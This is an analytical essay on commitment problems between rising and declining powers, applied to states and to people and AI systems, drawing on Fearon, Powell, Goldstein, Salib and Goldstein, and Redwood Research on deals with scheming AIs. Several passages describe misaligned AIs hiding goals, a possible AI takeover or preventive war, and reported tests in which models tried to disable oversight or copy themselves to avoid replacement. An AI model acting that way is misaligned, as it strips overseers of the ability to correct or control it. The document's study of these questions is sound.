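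The general condition for an attack is simple. Let r₁ be the rising side's chance of winning a war now, r₂ its chance in the second period, and c the cost of war to each side. Attacking now gives the strong side 2(1 − r₁) − c, and peace gives it at most 1 + (1 − r₂) − c. It therefore attacks when

r₂ > 2r₁.

The strong side attacks if the rising side's chance of winning will more than double, and here it rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The cost of war does not appear in the condition because it makes fighting less attractive by the same amount in both periods, as long as the strong side would still gain something by fighting in the second.

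The condition puts very weak agents at particular risk, because a small chance of winning doubles easily. Growth from 1% to 3% would be enough to prompt an attack. This assumes that the rising side sets the terms in the second period. If the strong side could still set them, it would keep 0.3 and leave the rising side only the 0.7 that it could get by fighting. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to the strong side, still less than the 1.7 from attacking. But in general the strong side would attack only if r₂ exceeded 2r₁ + 2c, so an agent growing from 1% to 3% would be safe.

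Powell gives a version of the condition that covers many kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the rising side's expected gain from fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, that gain increases by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7, while a war now would waste only 0.2. Powell shows that the same condition explains surprise attacks, where a side that waits gives its opponent the advantage of striking first, and some quarrels over strategic territory, where a concession makes the other side stronger.

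Neither side in this model has to be aggressive or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and destabilize their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more assertive Russian policy, and Russia would have been drawn into pursuing one whatever it had intended.

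The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, arguing that fear of Russia made Germany more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war alone. The motive can also exist without leading to war. The United States never started a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but in a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterrence might drive the country to war or to dictatorship, and wondered whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment.

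Other theorists have criticised the model itself. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that it does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, as fighting must if a war is to end in a settlement. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary but not sufficient for war. The model is therefore better at showing when a promise of future good treatment will fail to reassure a stronger agent than at predicting when that agent will attack.

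### Binding a stronger self

After power has shifted, the rising side can keep 0.3 by honouring its promise or 0.9 by breaking it and offering the strong side the minimum, so it gains 0.6 by cheating. Parfit's stranded motorist also had a reason not to pay once the danger had passed, but a court could have made him pay. Here, the shift in power that makes the promise due also leaves the strong side unable to enforce it.

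A shift in power rules out some of the devices that work between agents whose strength is stable. A hostage would have to be worth more than 0.6 to the rising side and stay out of its reach. If the side that is stronger now holds the hostage, the rising side may later be strong enough to take it back by force. The commitment therefore needs something that the shift doesn't weaken, such as an outside enforcer that remains stronger than both sides.

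The agent that makes the promise may also be different from the one that has to keep it. Powell gives the example that one Congress cannot bind the next. Rivals who never wanted the agreement may replace a government, or the government's own aims may change as it becomes stronger. Suppose the rising side's later leaders might ignore the promise and offer only 0.1. Then a promise of 0.7 is no longer enough, because the strong side would expect less than that on average. Even a promise of the entire second prize would be enough only if the strong side thought the rising side was at least two-thirds likely to keep its word.

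Divisions within a side can make peace harder to reach. Powell describes a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. It might accept peace if its domestic rivals could promise it a large enough share after they took over, but they can't make that promise binding either. So the faction may choose a war that makes no sense for the country as a whole.

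The rising side could instead limit its growth. If it held its second-period chance of winning to 0.2 instead of 0.8, the strong side could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting then, so the rising side would have to offer it that much. Peace would be worth 1.7 to the strong side, and the rising side would again keep 0.3, the same result as with a binding promise to pay. Limiting growth also has an advantage over a promise to pay, because the strong side may notice a breach while it can still respond. Fearon sees something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains.

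Slower growth can help too, because the rising side can then compensate the other for each small shift as it happens. Powell discusses an earlier result of Fearon's, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight if small concessions bring only small changes in strength, because the growing state can always limit its next demand to what the other is just willing to accept. But gaining a mountain pass, for example, might make a state suddenly much stronger. In a version of the model where war destroys a fraction d of the prize, Powell finds that the growing state's chance of victory must jump by at least d/(1 − d) to make fighting certain. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

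However, gradual growth protects the declining side only from war. In that model, the declining side gives up more and more territory and is just willing to accept each loss. A weaker agent that grows slowly may therefore survive without making a promise, while the agent that spared it ends up with little.

### Laboratory tests

This theory is hard to test on historical wars because researchers cannot easily measure how much leaders cared about the future or how likely they thought a later confrontation was. In an experiment reported in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley set the chance of a later meeting directly. Pairs of anonymous students divided a prize worth 1 point. Player A proposed a division, and player B could accept it or start a "war", a lottery in which the winner took the prize in every remaining period. Each player lost 0.2 points if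 there was a war. A's chance of winning was 30% in the first period and 70% from the second period on, so B was the declining side.

After each period, the game continued with a fixed probability, δ. Tingley set δ at 0.3 for one group of 36 students and 0.7 for another. Each student played two rounds of matches, facing all 11 other people in their session in each round, and earned a dollar per point in one round chosen at random.

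The numbers show why a longer expected future makes war more attractive. When δ is 0.7, the game lasts 3.3 periods on average, and B can expect about 2.1 points from fighting at once. Even if A gives B the whole first prize, peace is worth only about 1.6 points, because B will get small offers in all the later periods. When δ is 0.3, fighting is worth 0.8 points and peace up to about 1.1. The general condition, which Fearon derived for a game that can continue indefinitely, is that B attacks when

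δr₂ − r₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where r₁ and r₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is B's cost of war.

In the first round of matches, students rejected opening offers about equally often in both groups, 54% when the game was likely to continue (δ = 0.7) and 55% when it was not (δ = 0.3). In the second round, they rejected 63% and 51%, a difference that was only weakly significant. The contrast was clearer for generous offers. When second-round offers were at least 0.7, players rejected 61% of them if the game was likely to continue but only 35% if it was not. Players seemed to need experience to see the danger. In a follow-up, students who had heard a lecture on repeated games rejected opening offers 9 percentage points more often than those who had not, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

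Theory predicted that players would reject every opening offer when δ was 0.7 and none when it was 0.3, but the students' choices were far from these predictions. There were many wars when δ was 0.3, partly because the offers were too low. A should have offered 0.73, but the average offer was 0.56 in the first round and 0.63 in the second.

In most work on cooperation, people who expect to meet again have more reason to treat each other well. Thompson's patient superintelligence, for example, prefers taxing people to robbing them because it values their later output. Tingley shows that expecting to meet again can have the opposite effect when the weaker side is growing, because the declining side then has more to lose from the periods when it will be at the other's mercy. Patience has the same effect in the model, since δ can stand for how much the players value the future as well as for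 the chance that they meet again.

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This supports Powell's view that private information does not explain many wars, at least among people playing for small sums. The growing player in Tingley's experiment could not make a binding promise, so the experiment shows that people respond to the commitment problem but not whether they would trust a solution.

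### People and AI systems

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies the bargaining model to artificial intelligence. He considers AI systems that reason strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, have about as much power as humans, and could replace human workers across much of the economy. As these systems gained power relative to people, people might attack while they still had the advantage, or the AI systems might foresee this and attack first.

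Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a war between them. Test scores don't translate into odds of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and researchers understand little of how AI systems reach their decisions. People may also assume that machines will always be docile and put their own chance of winning close to 100%. A moderate disagreement would be enough to prevent a deal. In Fearon's $100 example, suppose people think they have a 90% chance of winning and the AI systems think their own chance is 60%. After the costs of fighting, war then seems worth $70 to people and $40 to the AI systems, which adds up to more than the $100 they have to divide.

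Goldstein argues that people and machines may disagree about the odds even when they are equally unsure, because they may interpret the same evidence differently and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. He proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, among other remedies. Measurement helps only with disagreement, though, and in the two-period example the strong side still attacks when both sides know every number. Accurate forecasts of rapid AI progress could even make the motive for a preventive attack clearer.

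Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI systems may speed up the development of better ones. He adds that some of the most important bargains would change the balance of power, such as letting AI systems improve themselves, which would make them stronger, or having them accept an off-switch, which would make them weaker. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing even a little of it would still allow a small shift in power.

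That last step is too quick, because by the condition derived above, a small shift need not cause a war. Fearon's result about territory also suggests that two sides can sometimes bargain through a long series of small shifts. Goldstein himself notes that sudden shifts may be the most dangerous and recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities. A cap would work the same way as the rising side limiting its chance of victory to 0.2. People also have more control over AI growth than Germany had over Russian railways, because they build the AI systems and supply their computers. They could slow that growth without attacking anyone, if competing developers and governments could agree to.

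Goldstein also fears a war between people and AI systems would be hard to limit. Human enemies often spare each other's cities or civilians because each side has some of its own to protect. AI systems may have neither, which leaves people with little to offer in return for restraint. He compares the choice to a game in which both sides do best by keeping the war limited, but each prefers total war if it expects the other to choose it. Fearon thinks small numbers of states could easily solve this kind of problem by communicating. People and AI systems could presumably communicate too, but they would still need to find limits that both cared about.

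Another objection is that AI systems would prefer to compromise because war usually brings greater losses. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a forum discussion, attributes this view of war to a large share of social scientists. But those losses show only that a better bargain exists. In the two-period example, both sides would gain from a binding promise, and the strong side attacks because it can't get one.

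The objection is stronger if defeating the AI systems would destroy what they produce. In the example, whoever wins the first war gets the second prize intact. If AI systems would have produced that prize and a war would destroy them, an attack would be worth only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The rising side could prevent it by handing over the first prize, worth 1, with no promise about the second. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people, which would make peace more valuable to both. Trade would protect the AI systems while people were stronger. Once the AI systems were stronger, people would need to be worth trading with or have some other leverage over them.

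The model also treats each side as a single agent. Goldstein argues that it applies equally to one powerful system, a swarm of copies or an alliance of different systems. Powell's account of quarrelling factions suggests that the differences matter, because a deal with one group may not bind the others. The problem of later selves would also be severe for AI systems, because developers retrain and replace them. The system that promises to treat people well may not be the one that is strong enough to break the promise. Even if people could read the first system's intentions perfectly, they would not know what its successor would do.

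## Outside enforcement of promises between unequal parties

A court or some other outside power can sometimes hold people to a promise they would otherwise break. Suppose there is no such power in the running game, and the weaker agent pays its 1.5 units in advance. The stronger agent then has 3.5 units if it keeps the peace, but 3.75 if it also seizes the weaker agent's last half unit and wastes half of that as before. The weaker agent therefore expects to lose everything whether or not it pays, so it doesn't pay, and the stronger agent takes everything and ends with 3.

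A court that would fine the stronger agent more than 0.25 units for breaking its word would make the deal hold. The stronger agent should welcome such a court, much as a corporation gains from the right to be sued, because the agent would end with 3.5 units instead of 3. If the court instead banned taking, with no payment in return, the fine would have to be more than 1 unit, and the stronger agent would have good reason to resist.

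The court must also be able to collect the fine, and an agent can become too strong for that. If the court succeeds only one time in ten, the fine must be more than 2.5 to protect the deal. Wealth can also weaken enforcement. If both agents become a hundred times richer, the stronger one gains 25 units from breaking the deal instead of 0.25, so a fine that used to be large enough no longer deters it.

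### The English crown and its lenders

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), the classic study of a stronger party that gained by binding itself, is about royal debt. A king could borrow money and then refuse to repay it, and no lender could force him. The paper argues that a ruler can win lenders' trust by building a record of repayment or by accepting rules that leave no room to cheat, but that a good record is seldom enough. A king who will need more loans has a reason to repay the last one, but in a war that threatens his survival he cares much less about future loans. He may also find another source of money and no longer need his old lenders. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

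The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, were short of money from the start. In 1617 the crown had revenues of £450,000 and spent £486,000. It sold land to cover its deficits, which reduced its income in later years, and it demanded "forced loans" under threat. In 1604–5 it borrowed £111,891, supposedly for one year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and judges became independent of the king. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, so it had its own reasons to stop the king from cheating his creditors. Between 1688 and 1697 government borrowing grew more than tenfold. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had become much more confident of being repaid.

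Sussman and Yafeh dispute this in a later paper with the same main title, *Constitutions and Commitment*. They find that the risk premium on British government debt, the extra interest lenders demand in case they lose their money, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. For much of the eighteenth century, interest rates also moved with wars and political instability.

Interest rates are a better test of lenders' trust than the amount borrowed, because a government at war wants to borrow more whether or not lenders trust it. If lenders had simply become more trusting, rates should have fallen. But both findings could be right if lenders doubted that the new regime would last but trusted Parliament to pay while it did.

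Parliament's interests mattered as well as its powers. A veto over the king protects lenders only if the people who hold it want the debts paid, and a Parliament of taxpayers with no money in government loans might have been glad to default. North and Weingast say that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have reasons to abide by it after making the bargain. The lenders were weak, but their ally controlled the king's taxes and had just helped replace one king with another.

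### A state that might outgrow every enforcer

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a much harder case, in which the state making the promise may become stronger than everyone who could enforce it. They imagine that the United States is about to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. These systems might give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Rivals might fear that it would then threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", and might start a preventive war. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but note that rivals could act on the fear of it anyway.

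The United States could respond by conveying information to persuade rivals that it does not want to trample them, or by changing its own future choices so that trampling them would no longer be worthwhile or possible. Patell and Guest sort the measures into two classes. *Costly signals* require the United States to accept or risk a loss, and can serve either approach. *Foreclosure guarantees* remove the option of trampling.

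Many costly signals fail because an aggressive government has more reason to send them than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would cost each side 10, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 10 on a gesture that prevented the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 60, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate later. So no amount of spending can show that a government is restrained. This holds whether it spends the money at once or in instalments, as long as it has to pay regardless of what it does later.

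A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise works better. In this example, even an aggressive government would gain nothing from trampling if it were sure to face a penalty of 50 or more, so rivals would not need to know whether the government was aggressive.

Such a penalty is hard to find. A president could promise restraint in public and risk disgrace for going back on it, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings with the offender, but a state with a decisive advantage may not care how they deal with it. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*.

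Patell and Guest also discuss the danger, which Powell raised too, that a government's aims may change. They call this the *type shift problem*. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 10 if it went to war. It would then prefer war if it saw more than a 10% chance that a restrained government would turn aggressive. Patell and Guest present this as a threat to penalties too, but judging by their own model, a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government would also stop one that became aggressive later, unless it wanted domination more than anyone had allowed for. The problem is much worse for promises that depend on the good character of the people now in office.

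Several measures the United States could take soon are of that kind, or carry only small penalties. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert action, and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest think none of these would be enough alone, though several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead rivals to expect such weapons soon.

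A larger penalty could come from *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps its promise. The deposit resembles a hostage, except that neither side holds it. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that the United States could keep using while it was in escrow, such as a large stock of AI chips in another country, which American developers would operate remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

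The right size for the deposit is unclear. A sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer, so the researchers speculate about depositing things that AI could not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also use its new strength to take the deposit back. If the host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, an aggressor would have to strike both the rival and the host at once. That would be harder than striking only one of them, but it might not be hard enough to deter an attack.

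*Automatic degradation* would have a machine impose the penalty. A system that detected an American first strike might, for example, cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. Once a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a false alarm, or an enemy that faked one, could trigger an automatic penalty and cripple a country that had kept its promise.

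Foreclosure guarantees would avoid the need for a penalty. One version is an *active shield*, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be able to check that the weapons had this limit and that the United States had no large arsenal without it. The weapons would also have to be hard to fool, because their owner would gain by faking an attack and its enemies would gain by hiding a real one. A simpler limit would be a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory, since it would only have to determine its own location.

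The other version is to build AI systems that can't help with trampling or that refuse to. Developers do not yet know how to make systems refuse reliably. Rivals would need proof that every system they knew of was built this way and that no others existed. Even a system that did only harmless research might make discoveries that led to weapons. A system that would never help with an attack might also help to build a successor that would.

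Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals were sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them, credible restraint would be very difficult, and possible only with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that it would then trample others. The rival would face a 12.5% chance of being trampled and, given the costs above, would attack. If modest measures reduced the third probability to 35%, the overall chance would fall below 9%, and the rival would hold back.

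Modest measures are therefore worth trying, but their effect may not last. As the technology gets closer, rivals may become surer that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will have it, and the same measures would then no longer reassure them. The researchers reply that the reassurance might not have to last long, because rivals may expect to catch up.

The strategy also depends on what the rivals can do now. The United States would accept these limits to avoid a damaging war, just as the English crown accepted Parliament's limits to get loans. A country that could neither fight nor lend would give the United States no such reason to accept them.

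### Property and contracts for AI systems

Goldstein's suggestion that AI systems should have property and contract rights, so that both sides benefit from peace, relies on a more familiar enforcer, the legal system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops it into a legal proposal. The paper considers AI systems of roughly human ability that are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals people don't want. The law treats such a system as its owner's property. The owner gains by deleting or retraining the system, which can protect its goals only by resisting.

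They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. People and AI systems each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

An obvious remedy is to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for example by giving them a right not to be deleted. People would still make them work mostly for human purposes, but would treat them well enough that they preferred obedience to war. In the model, obedient AI systems must get more than 1,000, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would have if they left the AI systems alone. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 units to share, and Salib and Goldstein use a split of 1,500 for AI systems and 3,500 for people. But if a lone attacker would get only 3,999, that is all there is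 to share, and no split satisfies both sides. People would also have to give something up every day to maintain the protection, so AI systems would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case and no one to bring it.

But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. It would need the right to own what it earned and to sue anyone who damaged it or its property. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each side gains 3 units from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained more than the 5,000 units it could have gained by attacking, so both prefer to keep trading.

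Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight given to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. This is wrong if discounting is heavy enough. An endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight that each side gives to the next exchange compared with this one. This total exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. With one exchange a year, reaching that threshold would take extraordinary patience. With one a day, each side would need to value next year at only about 80% of this year, which is much more plausible. Trade therefore has to be frequent as well as profitable. The model also keeps the gain from attacking fixed, although trade makes both sides richer and gives an attacker more to seize.

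Under this proposal, human courts would enforce the bargains, and an AI system could see for itself whether customers paid, whether judges ruled for AI systems that sued, and whether governments left AI systems' property alone. But it could not be sure that people would keep the law as it was. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would have little reason to repeal rights that made them richer. They compare AI systems to foreign companies, which can't vote but rarely face taxes high enough to wipe out their property, because such taxes would end the trade.

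They also cite evidence linking trade to peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This evidence supports the general idea, but it comes from groups of people with similar abilities, so it can't show what happens when one side no longer needs the other's work.

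The proposal is weakest at that point. Thompson argued that a superintelligence might still trade with people because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein add that human workers must not use up whatever the AI system is shortest of. If it is short of computer chips, it can save them for its most valuable work and pay people to maintain its machines, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, every worker competes with it for energy, and it would do better to take the power supply and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable system might solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion power. But such a system could also replace its human workers, which is the same weakness that Thompson's argument has.

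Another objection is that property would make AI systems more dangerous, because they could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, a system strong enough to be a threat attacks anyway if it has no rights, so giving it rights can at worst delay the war. They accept that the delay could be disastrous if the system used it to become unbeatable. To prevent this, they would make its rights depend on duties, such as not improving itself without human oversight and not buying weapons. Owning property and being able to trade would give the system something to lose by breaking these rules, which a system that already expects deletion lacks.

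This reply depends on the assumption that war is otherwise almost certain. If people and AI systems would have stayed at peace without new rights, making those systems richer could create a danger.

A much stronger AI system would keep honouring its contracts only while it gained more from trading with people than from seizing what they own. Salib and Goldstein accept that some systems would be too powerful for trade to restrain them, because they could win a war with almost no losses and had no use for human work. They suggest that people could keep war harmful to AI systems, for example with a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI system attacked. Losing that production would hurt AI systems far more than people, but the device is a threat, and a strong enough system would try to disable it before attacking.

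### Paying AI systems that cooperate

A company can make promises to its own AI systems without waiting for a change in the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargains with early schemers, misaligned AI systems that hide their real goals from their developers, to help prevent takeover attempts by later, more dangerous systems. In one version, the system agrees to be safe and useful for a few years, and people pay it afterwards if they can confirm that it kept its side and would spend the payment acceptably. The researcher Alexa Pan, quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, says it makes no difference whether AI systems have inner experiences, because they only need to act as if they can make deals.

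A deal's appeal to an AI system depends on what the system wants. Suppose a system thinks it has a 10% chance of seizing all future resources, which would be worth 100 to it, and would get nothing if it failed. An attempt is worth 10 to it on average. If it values every share of resources equally, an offer of 1% is worth only 1, and it refuses. But if its wants are modest, that 1% might give it most of what it wants and be worth 90. It would then accept if it thought people were more than about 11% likely to keep the promise. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* calls the case for deals extremely strong if schemers like this are possible, because satisfying them would take a small share of future resources.

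*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a bargain in which people let a young AI system grow into a superintelligence and it promises them a large share of the universe in return. The objection is that the system would probably not value keeping promises for its own sake, so once it was strong enough it would keep everything. The rising side's promise in the bargaining model has the same problem, which is a good reason not to make that bargain. The objection is weaker against deals in which the AI system does its part first, while people can still supervise it, and people do theirs later.

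But then the AI system has to trust people, who will be the stronger side when it is time to keep their promise. It can't take them to court, because the law gives it no right to enforce a contract. It can also check very little for itself. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, an August 2025 essay by Lukas Finnveden, describes AI systems as very vulnerable in this respect because people have so much control over them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, so a system that receives a genuine offer may reasonably take it for another test.

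As a remedy, Finnveden proposes that AI companies adopt a policy stating when they intend to be honest with their systems, and Forethought has drafted one. The draft would let companies use deception in tests, as long as they kept some kinds of statement truthful. A policy helps only if the AI system can tell the policy is real, and a developer that can fake an offer can also fake a policy. Widespread public discussion of the policy would be harder to fake, because AI systems learn from huge amounts of public text.

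People would have some reasons to pay even if nobody enforced the promise. The payment might be tiny compared with what they had gained, and later AI systems might be less willing to cooperate if people had cheated earlier ones. The second reason would disappear once people no longer needed such deals. Whether they paid would then depend on whether they felt bound by a promise to an AI system that had nothing more to offer. They would be in the same position as Parfit's motorist after he has been driven home.

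Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already made a smaller promise. In November 2025 it said that it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company existed. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. The promise could give models less reason to resist being replaced. In tests that Salib and Goldstein describe, researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them, and the models sometimes tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to another server.

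Nobody outside Anthropic enforces its promise to keep models in storage, apart from critics who could embarrass the company for breaking it, and a model cannot check that the company has kept them. The promise is still fairly believable because storage is cheap, so the company would gain little by breaking it. But a system that wants to achieve something in the world gets almost nothing from sitting unused on a disk, unless it expects someone to run it again. The promise also doesn't depend on the model doing anything in return, so it gives a much stronger AI system no new reason to treat people well.

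### Contracts that carry themselves out

A *smart contract* is a program that carries out an agreement automatically. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, so neither party can stop it or change its terms alone. Suppose the weaker agent's 2 units are digital money and it locks 1.5 of them in a smart contract. The contract will pay the stronger agent at the end of the year if there has been no attack. The weaker agent could not release the money early, even under threat. The stronger agent would get 3.5 units by waiting and only 2.25 by attacking, because it could seize only the half unit outside the contract.

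A smart contract can enforce a promise only with assets on the ledger. It can move digital money but can't guard a harvest or stop an army. It also relies on someone to report whether an attack has taken place. The stronger agent could bribe or threaten that person, and collect the locked money as well as the spoils. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) stress in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that a commitment can be perfectly credible and still fail because its inputs do not reflect the true state of the world.

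Blockchains also bring back some of the middlemen they are supposed to replace. Someone has to decide the order in which transactions take effect, and Sun and colleagues explain that these operators can profit by looking at other people's transactions and inserting their own just before or after them. Cryptographic proofs can guarantee that some computations ran correctly, but they are slow and take a lot of computing power. Most systems therefore rely on catching and punishing cheats, which works badly when a single act of cheating can earn more than the punishment takes away. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which people exploited such a gap and caused losses of $20 million. An agent strong enough to seize or switch off the computers that keep the ledger could also stop the contract from being carried out.

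## Treating the weaker as one hopes to be treated by the stronger

An agent too powerful for any court to restrain may still worry about meeting a more powerful one. If that stronger agent will treat it as it has treated weaker agents, it has a reason to be kind even to Hume's powerless creatures, which can do nothing for it.

### Seneca's rule

In *On Master and Slave*, a letter to his friend Lucilius, the Roman philosopher Seneca advises, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." He describes masters who make their slaves stand hungry and silent through long dinners and have them beaten for coughing. Such masters, he says, should remember that someone else may have just as much power over them. Seneca expects a reader to object that they have no master. He replies that the reader is still young and may have one yet, and asks if the reader knows at what age Hecuba,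 the queen of Troy, and the philosopher Plato became captives.

Some of the other reasons for kindness in Seneca's letter are familiar. Slaves who could talk freely with their masters used to risk their lives for them and keep silent under torture, while cruel masters turn their slaves into enemies. Seneca also describes Callistus, whose master put him up for sale with the good-for-nothing slaves. Callistus later became powerful, and Seneca saw his former master waiting in line at Callistus's door and being refused entry while others went in. A slave can take this kind of revenge only if he rises above the master who wronged him.

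Seneca's rule covers those slaves too, but he doesn't explain how following it would protect a master. *The Perversion of Nature in the Slavery of Seneca's 47th Letter* points out that he thought anyone might fall into another's power at any time. That thought may move a master to pity, but it gives a self-interested master a reason to be kind only if the people who might enslave him would care how he had treated his own slaves. Seneca does not suggest that Hecuba's captors asked how she had treated hers.

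### A chain of ever stronger agents

A modern version of the argument adds this missing link. Civilization B discovers a weaker civilization, A, and can take whatever it wants. Later a still stronger civilization, C, discovers B, and then D discovers C, and so on. Each meeting is an instance of the running game, so every civilization between the first and the last plays it twice, once as the stronger side and once as the weaker.

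If everyone takes, each of these civilizations gets 3 units from the first meeting and nothing from the second. If everyone spares, each gets 2 units from each meeting, or 4 in total. But B can't get this better result by sparing A, because A has no way to repay it. Suppose instead that every civilization spares a weaker one if the weaker one spared the civilization below it, and otherwise takes. A has nobody below it, so B treats A as if it had been kind.

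Let r be the chance that an agent will later meet a stronger one that knows its record and follows the rule. Taking gains the agent 1 unit now and costs it 2r units later on average, because an agent that loses everything gets 0 instead of 2. Sparing therefore pays when

2r ≥ 1, or r ≥ ½.

In general, r must be at least the agent's loss from restraint divided by its loss from later ill-treatment. An agent that gives less weight to the distant future needs a higher r.

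One half is a demanding threshold because r combines several chances. Suppose an agent is 79% sure that it will meet someone stronger, 79% sure that a stronger agent would know its record, and 79% sure that such an agent would follow the rule. Then r is only about 49%, which is below the threshold, so the agent takes from weaker agents. Stronger agents that rob everyone or spare everyone add nothing to r, because the record doesn't affect how they behave. A stronger agent that preferred to rob the generous, perhaps because generosity had left them weaker, would reduce r.

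The weaker agent may be able to raise r a little by leaving evidence of how the stronger one treated it. The stronger agent has a reason to destroy that evidence, and exterminating the weaker agent may be the easiest way to do so. The rule therefore has to cover cases where there is no evidence. Killers who leave no witnesses go unpunished if judges assume the best, but assuming the worst means that unrecorded kindness goes unrewarded.

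Taking can also lower r, the chance of meeting a stronger rule-follower, by making the taker stronger. If B's chance is 60% after sparing A but 45% after taking from A, the 45% applies to taking, so B loses 0.9 units on average by taking and gains 1. One critic of the argument imagines lions that ignore talk of dragons, eat more gazelles than their cautious neighbours and so leave more offspring, whether or not dragons exist.

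Supporters reply that a vast civilization might leave a weaker one a small region of its own while giving up almost nothing, which seems worthwhile even if the danger from a stronger agent is remote. But a stronger agent that copied this treatment would leave the vast civilization only a small region too. If B goes a fraction x of the way from taking to sparing, it gives up x units and can hope for 2x in return, so the threshold is still one half.

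Kindness that requires little sacrifice lowers the threshold only if bare survival is worth much more than anything beyond it. Suppose B gives up 0.05 units by leaving A enough to survive, and values its own bare survival at 1.5. A chance of about 3% would then be enough. The argument therefore gives the strong a better reason not to exterminate the weak than to give them a fair share.

There is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes, because an agent gains nothing from kindness that nobody rewards. Supporters expect civilizations to settle on the kinder equilibrium, since all of them except perhaps the strongest would be better off. But that benefit doesn't explain how the rule would become widely shared. Even if B is certain to meet a stronger agent that knows its record, B gains by sparing A only if at least half of such agents follow the rule. Until then, each new follower loses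 by adopting it.

### Punishing a rule-breaker

Contrary to what supporters claim, the kinder equilibrium is not subgame perfect if agents judge one another only by how they treated the agent directly below them. In that case, an agent can gain by departing from the rule after someone else has broken it.

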